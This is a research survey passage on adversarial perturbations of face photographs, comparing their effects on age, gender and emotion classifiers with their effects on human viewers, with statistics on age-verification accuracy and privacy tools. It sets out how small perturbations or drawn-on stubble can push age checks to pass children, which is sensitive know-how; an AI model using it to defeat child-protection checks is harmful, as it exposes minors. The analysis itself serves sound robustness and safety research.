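Suppose a viewer places each face on a scale from human to monkey, with some random variation from one look to the next, and answers "monkey" whenever a face falls past a boundary. If the viewer calls an unaltered human face a monkey 3% of the time, that face lies 1.88 standard deviations from the boundary. A perturbation that people choose in 52% of paired comparisons has a d′ of 0.07, so it moves the face by at most 0.07 standard deviations. The rate of "monkey" answers then becomes

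Φ(−1.88 + 0.07) ≈ 3.5%

An experiment would need about 19,000 answers for each kind of picture to have an 80% chance of detecting this rise of half a percentage point. Yuan and colleagues collected 80 to 100 answers for each method at each size. A paired-choice experiment would need about 4,900 trials to detect the same perturbation.

The real gap in sensitivity between naming and paired choice is probably wider, because many of the mistakes on clear photographs are slips, such as pressing the wrong key. If the face lies 4 standard deviations from the boundary, the perturbation raises the rate of perceptual errors from about 3 in 100,000 to 4 in 100,000, which is too small a change for any naming experiment to detect. In a paired choice, the distance to the boundary does not matter, because the viewer only compares two versions of the same picture.

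The calculation also works for larger perturbations. When Veerabadran and colleagues gave people unlimited time to tell cats from dogs at ε = 32, errors rose from 8.9% on controls to 13.5%, a shift of about 0.24 standard deviations. The same shift would raise errors on a human face from 3% to about 5%, or roughly two extra mistakes in 80 to 100 answers. Yuan and colleagues could easily have missed an effect of this size.

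Showing pictures very briefly makes naming tasks more sensitive because it brings every picture closer to the boundary. According to Yuan and colleagues, people in the 2018 experiment by Elsayed and colleagues classified only about 65% of the unaltered pictures correctly. At that level, a shift of 0.24 standard deviations would raise the error rate from 35% to 44%. That nine-point rise is at the top of the 4-to-9-point range that Veerabadran and colleagues estimated from the data.

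On the same scale, the neuron model's 64% corresponds to a shift of about 2.2 standard deviations, assuming that people again misjudged 3% of unaltered faces. That is about nine times the shift from the ordinary networks at ε = 32 and about 30 times their shift at ε = 2. In a paired comparison with the original, people would pick the altered face as more monkey-like about 94% of the time.

The choice of question matters in the same way for age. Suppose a perturbation adds 0.3 years to perceived age, and guesses vary with a standard deviation of 4 years. If viewers on average think the woman in the portrait is 23, about 10.6% of them would say she is under 18 before the perturbation and 9.3% after it. For a face that looks exactly 18 on average, the proportion who say "over 18" would rise from 50% to 53%, and for a face that looks 30, almost nobody's answer would change. An experiment that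 asked only whether people were adults could therefore find no effect even if every face looked slightly older. Asking for an age in years, or which of two versions looks older, avoids this problem.

### Faces on the border between two emotions

In *Synthesizing Images on Perceptual Boundaries of ANNs for Uncovering Human Perceptual Variability*, Deng, Zhang and colleagues (2025) used an attribute classifier to create faces with ambiguous expressions. They tested whether people also disagree about faces that leave a classifier undecided between, for example, anger and fear.

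The researchers generated new faces instead of adding small perturbations to photographs. They started from the embedding of a face and used an image generator to move it towards a point where the classifier gave high scores to two chosen emotions. A second generator then drew a new picture from the result. The researchers kept a picture only if its scores for both emotions were in the top quarter of those for a standard collection of photographs. The method did not limit how much the colour values could change, so the new face could differ from the original in every pixel. The experiment is therefore not evidence about faint changes.

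One hundred people took part online. Each face appeared for a fifth of a second, and the participant then chose one of six emotions. The researchers excluded people who got more than a few check questions wrong, which left 66 participants, 1,678 pictures and 22,450 answers (about 13 per picture).

Deng and colleagues sorted the pictures by how people responded. They counted a picture as a success if more than 60% of the answers named one of the two chosen emotions and each emotion received more than 25%. If more than 60% named one of the two but people mostly chose the same one, the researchers called the result a bias. Nearly 80% of the pictures fell into one of these two groups.

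Random guessing would produce such a result for only about 3% of the pictures, but guessing is too low a baseline. A face that everyone sees as angry counts as a bias whenever anger is one of the two chosen emotions, even though the face is not ambiguous. The researchers kept only pictures that scored highly for both, so people would probably have agreed with at least one of the two emotions fairly often anyway. Deng and colleagues do not report a comparison with faces generated without the classifier's guidance, which would have shown how much the guidance contributed.

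They also measured how evenly people's answers were spread across the six emotions and compared this with how uncertain a classifier was. For one classifier, the correlation was only 0.26, but it rose to 0.85 after they trained the classifier further on people's answers. Before that training, the classifier's uncertainty was a weak guide to which faces would divide people, so an attacker who moves a face to a classifier's boundary between "young" and "not young" can't assume that people will also find its age ambiguous.

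A model's accuracy on ordinary faces may not show how closely it resembles human perception. *Human face perception reflects inverse-generative and naturalistic discriminative objectives* (Guo, Schütt and colleagues, 2026) compared six networks of the same basic design, trained on different tasks such as identifying people or reconstructing pictures. In the study, 864 people ranked pairs of computer-generated faces by how different the two faces looked. All six networks predicted the rankings about equally well for randomly chosen faces seen from the front. Their accuracy differed clearly on pairs the researchers had designed so that the networks' predictions conflicted.

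Networks trained on real photographs usually matched people better than similar networks trained on artificial faces, although none of the six fully explained people's rankings of the specially designed pairs. Guo and colleagues did not use small perturbations or ask about age, but their result suggests that two age models with the same average error could rely on different cues, and that perturbations from one might affect people more than those from the other.

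### Restored faces that come out older

A perturbation can also reach people indirectly, through software that redraws the picture, as in the attack on GFPGAN in *The Perception-Robustness Tradeoff in Deterministic Image Restoration*. Ohayon, Michaeli and Elad shrank 1,000 celebrity portraits to 32 by 32 pixels and added random noise with a standard deviation of 10 levels. GFPGAN then restored each one to 512 by 512 pixels. This raises the number of colour values from 3,072 to 786,432, so the network has to generate most of the detail.

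The attacker changed each value of the small picture by up to 16 levels, over 100 steps, so that an age classifier would put the restored face in its oldest group. For a similar attack on gender with the same limit, the researchers write that they could barely see a difference between the original and attacked inputs. They did not test this with viewers, and the noise already in the pictures would help hide the change.

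A different age model, which the attack had not used, estimated the ages of the faces.

| Pictures | Average estimated age |
|---|---|
| Original portraits | 32.7 |
| Restored by GFPGAN | 32.3 |
| Restored by GFPGAN after the attack | 38.8 |
| Restored by RRDB | 30.0 |
| Restored by RRDB after the attack | 33.9 |

The attack therefore added 6.5 years on average to the estimated age of the faces that GFPGAN restored. The standard deviation of the estimates also grew from 5.9 to 8.9 years, so some faces probably aged much more than others.

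A similar attack on gender raised the share of restored faces that a second model classified as female from 63.3% to 72.2%. Some of these faces had gained make-up or jewellery. The researchers also looked for small changes that would make the restored face as different as possible, without targeting any attribute. Inputs that differed by no more than 8 levels could produce restored versions of a single face that differed in apparent gender and hair texture.

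Ohayon and colleagues prove that this sensitivity is unavoidable in a restoration model that always gives the same output for the same input, if its results look realistic and fit the damaged picture. A blurred face might belong to someone of 35 or someone of 45. A model can average the possibilities, which gives a stable but blurry result, or it can draw one sharp face, in which case a small change to the input may be enough to make it draw the other. The theorem puts a lower limit on the model's sensitivity K, the largest possible ratio between a change in the output and the change in the input that caused it:

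K ≥ m₁/√W − m₂

Here m₁ and m₂ are positive constants, and W is the statistical distance between pairs of damaged and restored pictures and pairs of damaged and original pictures. As the restorations become more convincing, W approaches zero and the minimum sensitivity grows without limit.

The researchers trained RRDB, the comparison model in the table, only to minimise the average error in each pixel, which makes the model stable but its faces blurry. The attack on gender did not work on it, and the proportion of faces classified as female even fell slightly, from 59.1% to 56.9%.

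No one asked people how old the restored faces looked. The RRDB results suggest that people would see a smaller shift in age than the 6.5 years that the second age model estimated for GFPGAN. That model also estimated a rise of 3.9 years for RRDB, although Ohayon and colleagues judged that RRDB had failed to produce convincing signs of ageing. The model may therefore have responded partly to patterns that people would not read as age. However, some of GFPGAN's faces have wrinkles, and someone who saw only the restored picture would probably think that the person was older and would have no chance to notice the perturbation.

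## What the findings mean for the reliability of face-attribute classifiers

Suppose a perturbation to the portrait of the twenty-year-old woman raises an age model's estimate from 22 to 45. If viewers still think she looks 23, the model has failed, whether its developers meant it to estimate true age or perceived age. The evidence on ordinary networks mostly points to this outcome, because changing pixels by a few levels alters the classifier's output but barely affects people's judgements.

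If the perturbation also changes viewers' judgements, whether the classifier has made an error depends on what it is meant to predict. A model of true age is wrong if its estimate shifts with theirs, since editing a photograph doesn't make the person in it older. A model of perceived age should predict viewers' answers, so if the perturbation makes them guess 26 instead of 23, its estimate should rise by three years. The table assumes that the classifier was right about the original picture.

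| What the perturbation changes | Verdict if the label means true age | Verdict if the label means perceived age |
|---|---|---|
| Only the classifier's output | Error | Error |
| The output and viewers' judgement | Error | Correct if both move by the same amount |
| Only viewers' judgement | Correct | Error |

An age check on a website needs true age, while a tool that predicts first impressions needs perceived age. The labels in common datasets such as CelebA and UTKFace don't always fit either purpose.

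If a perturbation shifts viewers' judgement of a face's age, a classifier's estimate should shift by the same amount, and any further change is error. An effect as strong as the one Veerabadran and colleagues measured with objects at ε = 2 would shift perceived age by about 0.28 years. If the same perturbation adds 23 years to a model's estimate, the model is still wrong by more than 22 years. With a yes-or-no label, a tiny shift can legitimately change the answer for a face near the boundary, such as one that viewers put at 17.9 on average when the limit is 18. But if perceived ages ranged evenly from 10 to 70, only about one face in 200 would lie within 0.28 years below the limit. Rozsa and colleagues changed the classifier's "Young" label for most of their 1,000 photographs, far more than such borderline cases could account for.

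### When an unchanged output is the mistake

Tests of robustness usually assume that the correct label stays the same for every change up to some ε. *Excessive Invariance Causes Adversarial Vulnerability* (2018) showed the opposite problem, in which the content that defines a picture's category can change almost arbitrarily without changing the network's activations. It attributed this to classifiers' reliance on a few highly predictive features. *Exploiting Excessive Invariance caused by Norm-Bounded Adversarial Robustness* (Jacobsen, 2019) then found that training a classifier to resist perturbations can make this problem worse.

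Tramèr, Behrmann and colleagues (2020) make the general argument in *Fundamental Tradeoffs between Invariance and Sensitivity to Adversarial Perturbations*. Let ε* be the smallest change that makes people give a picture a different label. If a classifier resists only changes smaller than ε*, a larger change that people ignore may still mislead it. If it resists changes larger than ε*, it will keep the old label on some pictures that people now label differently. No threshold avoids both problems, because the size of a change in colour values doesn't match its effect on what people see. Tramèr and colleagues prove that constructing a distance measure that does match is as hard as the classification task itself, since anyone who had one could label a new picture by finding the nearest labelled picture.

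The same mismatch occurs with faces. Brightening a portrait by 10 levels probably doesn't change how old the person looks, but the blotchy pattern that Menzel and colleagues added made faces look 1.2 years older, even though it typically changed pixels by only 4 or 5 levels. A model of perceived age whose output stayed the same under every change of up to 10 levels would not reproduce this difference.

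Tramèr and colleagues tested their argument on handwritten digits. They altered 100 digits automatically and 50 by hand to resemble other digits, then asked 40 people to label them. An alteration succeeded if at least 70% of the people who saw the digit agreed on a new label. When each pixel could change by up to 40% of its full range, 37% of the automatic alterations and 88% of the manual ones succeeded.

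The researchers then tested a model with a mathematical guarantee of at least 87% accuracy against changes of this size. It kept the original label on 96% of the automatically altered digits, but matched the labels people gave after the changes on only 63% of those digits and 12% of the ones altered by hand. The proof is valid, but it defines accuracy by the original label, even when people no longer give that label. Models trained against larger perturbations also agreed with people less often on the altered digits.

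Ordinary accuracy tests can miss this failure if the data contain a predictive cue that is very hard to disturb. In the digit dataset, the number of bright pixels helps to predict whether a digit is an 8, though it has little to do with what makes a digit an 8. An age model could similarly rely on hair and ignore new wrinkles.

A change of 40% of the range is 102 levels, many times larger than the perturbations that matter for faces, so the digit results show how the problem can arise but not how often it would. In *Adversarial Robustness Limits via Scaling-Law and Human-Alignment Studies*, Bartoldson, Diffenderfer and colleagues (2024) found the same problem at ε = 8 in very small colour photographs of animals and vehicles. Their best adversarially trained model classified 73.71% of 10,000 attacked pictures correctly. Three members of the research team and GPT-4 then labelled the 2,629 that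 the model got wrong. By the researchers' criteria, 727 of these no longer fitted their original labels, so more than a quarter of the model's recorded errors were questionable. In 39% of the 727, the model and most of the people gave the same "wrong" answer.

Leaving out the pictures that no longer fitted their labels raised the model's score to 79.49%. The estimate is rough because the three raters worked on the project and the pictures contain so little detail that small changes can hide an animal. Perturbations from ordinary networks influence people much less, so they should produce fewer pictures that no longer fit their labels. For now, the problem mainly affects tests of adversarially trained models of perceived age.

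Such a test would need new guesses from viewers for the perturbed pictures, because the old labels can't show whether perceived age has changed. It would also need to measure agreement with people separately from robustness, as Reznik and colleagues recommend. People largely agreed about the pictures that Reznik and colleagues designed to make robust classifiers disagree, and the majority answer of the other participants predicted a person's choice 85.0% to 86.8% of the time.

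### A face near an age limit of 18

The figures in this example are illustrative, since nobody has measured such a shift on faces. Suppose that viewers put a 17-year-old's face at 17 on average, with a standard deviation of 4 years. The proportion who would answer "18 or over" is

1 − Φ((18 − 17)/4) = 40.1%

If a perturbation raises the average guess by 0.28 years, the proportion becomes

1 − Φ((18 − 17.28)/4) = 42.9%

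Out of 1,000 viewers, about 27 more would let the person through. Even this is probably an overestimate, because the shift from the original picture might be only half as large, which would give 41.5%.

A classifier that estimates 17 for this picture rejects it every time. If the perturbation raises the estimate by just over a year, the classifier accepts the picture every time.

Human review can catch such a failure when the model's estimate is far from how old the person looks. Almost no reviewer will agree with an estimate of 35, for example. But a reviewer has little reason to object to an estimate of 19, because four in ten viewers would have put the original image at 18 or over. Asking for an identity document is a better check near the age limit, because it doesn't depend on how old the face looks.

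If a platform sends reviewers only pictures with borderline age estimates, a perturbed picture that the model estimates to show a 30-year-old never reaches them. Even if it did, they might not notice a faint perturbation.

Some age checks add a safety margin. Under a "Challenge 25" rule, anyone who appears younger than 25 has to provide further evidence of their age. In the example, 2.3% of viewers would put the face at 25 or over before the perturbation, and 2.7% would after it. The margin also makes the classifier harder to attack, because the estimate must rise by eight years instead of one. But in the earlier linear example, changing each value by 2 levels added 23 years to the estimate, so a margin can't be the only defence.

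### Official accuracy figures

Safety margins work much better against ordinary errors. NIST measures these errors in a continuing evaluation of age-estimation software that developers submit. In 2014, the most accurate algorithm had a mean absolute error of 4.3 years. By October 2024, the leading algorithm's error was between 2.7 and 2.8 years on application and border-crossing photographs, according to *Age estimation leaders emerge in NIST evaluation*, from the trade publication Biometric Update. Accuracy varies between groups. Biometric Update's *ROC impresses in NIST biometric age estimation benchmark, Shufti makes debut* reports that the lowest error for South Asian women was 2.5 years in the February 2026 update.

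For age limits, the false positive rate is the more useful figure. *Face Analysis Technology Evaluation* (Hanaoka, Ngan and colleagues, 2024) calculates it for Challenge 25 as the proportion of people aged 14 to 17 whom the software estimates to be over 25. Biometric Update's *Biometric age estimation graduates with high marks from NIST* reports rates from 4.7% to 35.3% in the first results, from May 2024. Its *NIST biometric age estimation update show demographic, accuracy gains* reports that the lowest rate had fallen to 1.7%, plus or minus 1 percentage point, by 15 May 2026. At that rate, about 17 in every 1,000 people aged 14 to 17 would pass without altering anything.

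These figures come mostly from official photographs, such as visa pictures and mugshots, whose subjects had little opportunity to manipulate the image. The NIST evaluation also examines eyeglasses, image quality and head rotation, but its report has no chapter on adversarial perturbations.

Average accuracy is a poor guide to how a model will respond to deliberate changes. In Sarridis and colleagues' study of drawn-on facial hair and make-up, three models had almost the same mean absolute error on UTKFace, between 3.0 and 3.3 years. Yet adding stubble to children's photographs flipped 7.3% of one model's correct answers, 19.0% of another's and 37.3% of the third's.

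### Visible changes at a threshold of 13

Sarridis and colleagues published that study in July 2026. They tested three vision models, two models that link pictures with text, and two that answer written questions about pictures. The photographs came from three datasets, and each child appeared once unaltered and once with each of four simple digital overlays. The table gives averages across all models and datasets.

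| Overlay | Children correctly placed under 13 | Correct answers flipped | Average change in estimated age |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 87.9% | – | – |
| Beard stubble | 71.2% | 20.8% | +2.9 years |
| Lipstick | 80.7% | 9.9% | +1.6 years |
| Eye make-up | 86.8% | 4.8% | −0.2 years |
| Moustache | 87.9% | 2.5% | +0.1 years |

Eye make-up and moustaches flipped some correct answers but also corrected some wrong ones, so overall accuracy hardly changed. The models differed widely, which the averages don't show. Depending on the dataset, stubble flipped 42.5% to 61.4% of correct answers from the most vulnerable model, MiVOLO, but only 0.2% to 7.3% of those from the most resistant, LLaVA-1.6. The researchers counted one dataset's whole 8-to-13 age group as under 13, which adds a small error.

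The researchers compared races and genders using children labelled as 3 to 9 years old, so every flip was an error of at least four years. Stubble flipped 24.0% of correct answers for Indian children, 23.7% for Black children, 19.2% for Middle Eastern children, 17.9% for Latino children, 17.7% for white children, 15.2% for Southeast Asian children and 13.9% for East Asian children. With lipstick, the rate was highest for Black children (11.4%) and lowest for East Asian children (6.1%).

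Girls had higher flip rates than boys for every overlay. The gap was largest for eye make-up (4.8% compared with 2.4%) and lipstick (10.2% compared with 7.8%), and smaller for stubble (19.2% compared with 17.9%) and moustaches (2.0% compared with 1.9%). The study gives no margins of error for these comparisons, so the smallest gaps may be due to chance. It also does not establish why the rates differed.

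When the researchers used an image generator to add realistic beards, 36.3% of correct answers flipped and the average estimate rose by 6.5 years. A realistic beard might also make a twelve-year-old look older to people. If so, a model of perceived age should raise its estimate somewhat, but an age check should still not let the child through.

The researchers improved accuracy considerably by training a small classifier on each model's internal features, leaving the model itself unchanged. Altered pictures made up just 1% of the examples of children. MiVOLO's accuracy on its worst overlay was 93.0% with the best training method and 59.2% with ordinary training on the same pictures. But the test used the same overlays as the training, so it doesn't show whether the classifier would resist real make-up or a calculated perturbation. The scores also cover only children, so a classifier can raise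 them by rejecting more adults.

Sarridis and colleagues note that they did not photograph anyone wearing real make-up, and that platforms may combine a face estimate with other signals, such as account activity. The flip rates therefore describe only the face model, not a complete age check.

### People who perturb their own photographs

A classifier's error is a failure in an age check, but it helps people who want to hide their age or gender from software. A perturbation that stops an advertiser from estimating a user's age could also mislead a system that protects children.

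Tools that hide identity do not automatically hide attributes. Yang and colleagues tested eight recent ones, and fewer than 3% of the resulting pictures caused classifiers to get the person's attributes wrong. Their own tool, which targets attributes, concentrates the perturbation in one region around the facial features. It takes about 1.5 seconds per photograph, which would be acceptable for uploading a picture but too slow for a video call.

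The 30 volunteers in their user study generally preferred pictures with added perturbations to pictures with faces redrawn by software. Most considered the redrawn faces unsuitable for social media. Yang and colleagues' tool received the best ratings overall, which suggests that the protection is socially acceptable. However, a small shift in perceived age wouldn't show up in these ratings.

Protection also has to keep working after attempts to remove it. In Yang and colleagues' tests, software trained to remove the perturbations lowered the success rate by only about 10%. Inpainting, which regenerates parts of the picture, reduced it to 69.7%.

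*Make Identity Unextractable yet Perceptible* argues that perturbations give users a false sense of privacy. Its most persuasive argument is that a photograph posted today keeps the same perturbation, while companies can keep improving the software that analyses it. Perturbations also transfer poorly between systems, and photo-sharing sites may weaken them by compressing the picture.

The paper's experiments concern identity, not age or gender. Face-recognition services from Amazon and Face++ still matched most of the photographs to the right person after three protection methods had altered them. Light JPEG compression weakened two of the methods, though other protections described earlier survived much stronger compression. The random-noise test is less realistic because the noise had a standard deviation of 0.1. If colours run from 0 to 1, that is about 25 levels out of 255, far more than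 an upload would normally add.

Attribute protection can also stop working as it ages, and people have no easy way to check whether it has. It may still be useful against large-scale collection. If a company analyses millions of photographs with one model, a method that defeats that model on even half of them makes the company's data much less reliable, although it does not guarantee protection for any one user.

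### Small biases across many viewers

Veerabadran and colleagues warn that a weak effect could still be reliable across a population. This warning concerns people rather than classifiers. Software can generate perturbations automatically for huge numbers of pictures, and viewers might dismiss a perturbation as noise without connecting it to their impression. The researchers suggest that an attack might make a politician's photograph look more cat-like. They also ask whether an attack could make a person seem more trustworthy, but they did not test this.

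Suppose that half of the people who see a politician's portrait would call the person trustworthy. If a perturbation moved their impressions by 0.07 standard deviations, as the 52% result for objects might suggest, the proportion would rise to roughly 52.8%, or about 28,000 more people in an audience of a million. An experiment would need about 5,000 people for each version of the portrait to have an 80% chance of detecting this difference.

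The effect would probably be smaller. The 52% comes from side-by-side comparisons, which overstated the shift for single faces about sevenfold in the facial-contrast experiments by Porcheron and colleagues. The same reduction here would leave 4,000 extra favourable answers per million. Many viewers would also have an existing opinion of the politician, and a favourable answer about a face does not mean the viewer will vote for that person.

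Trustworthiness may also be harder to target than an object category. Even the visible edits that Roygaga and colleagues made to real faces succeeded for only about half of the pairs. Anyone who can choose which photograph the public sees could probably raise perceived trustworthiness more by picking one with a warmer smile than by altering the image.

The measured effects don't support the idea that faint perturbations could sway large numbers of people, but they don't rule it out. Nobody has tested whether the bias builds up when people see many perturbed pictures of the same person. Perturbations from adversarially trained models influence people more, although the strongest ones are probably visible. A company with millions of users could also test different versions of a picture on them and keep whichever worked best, without relying on perturbations that transfer from a model to people.
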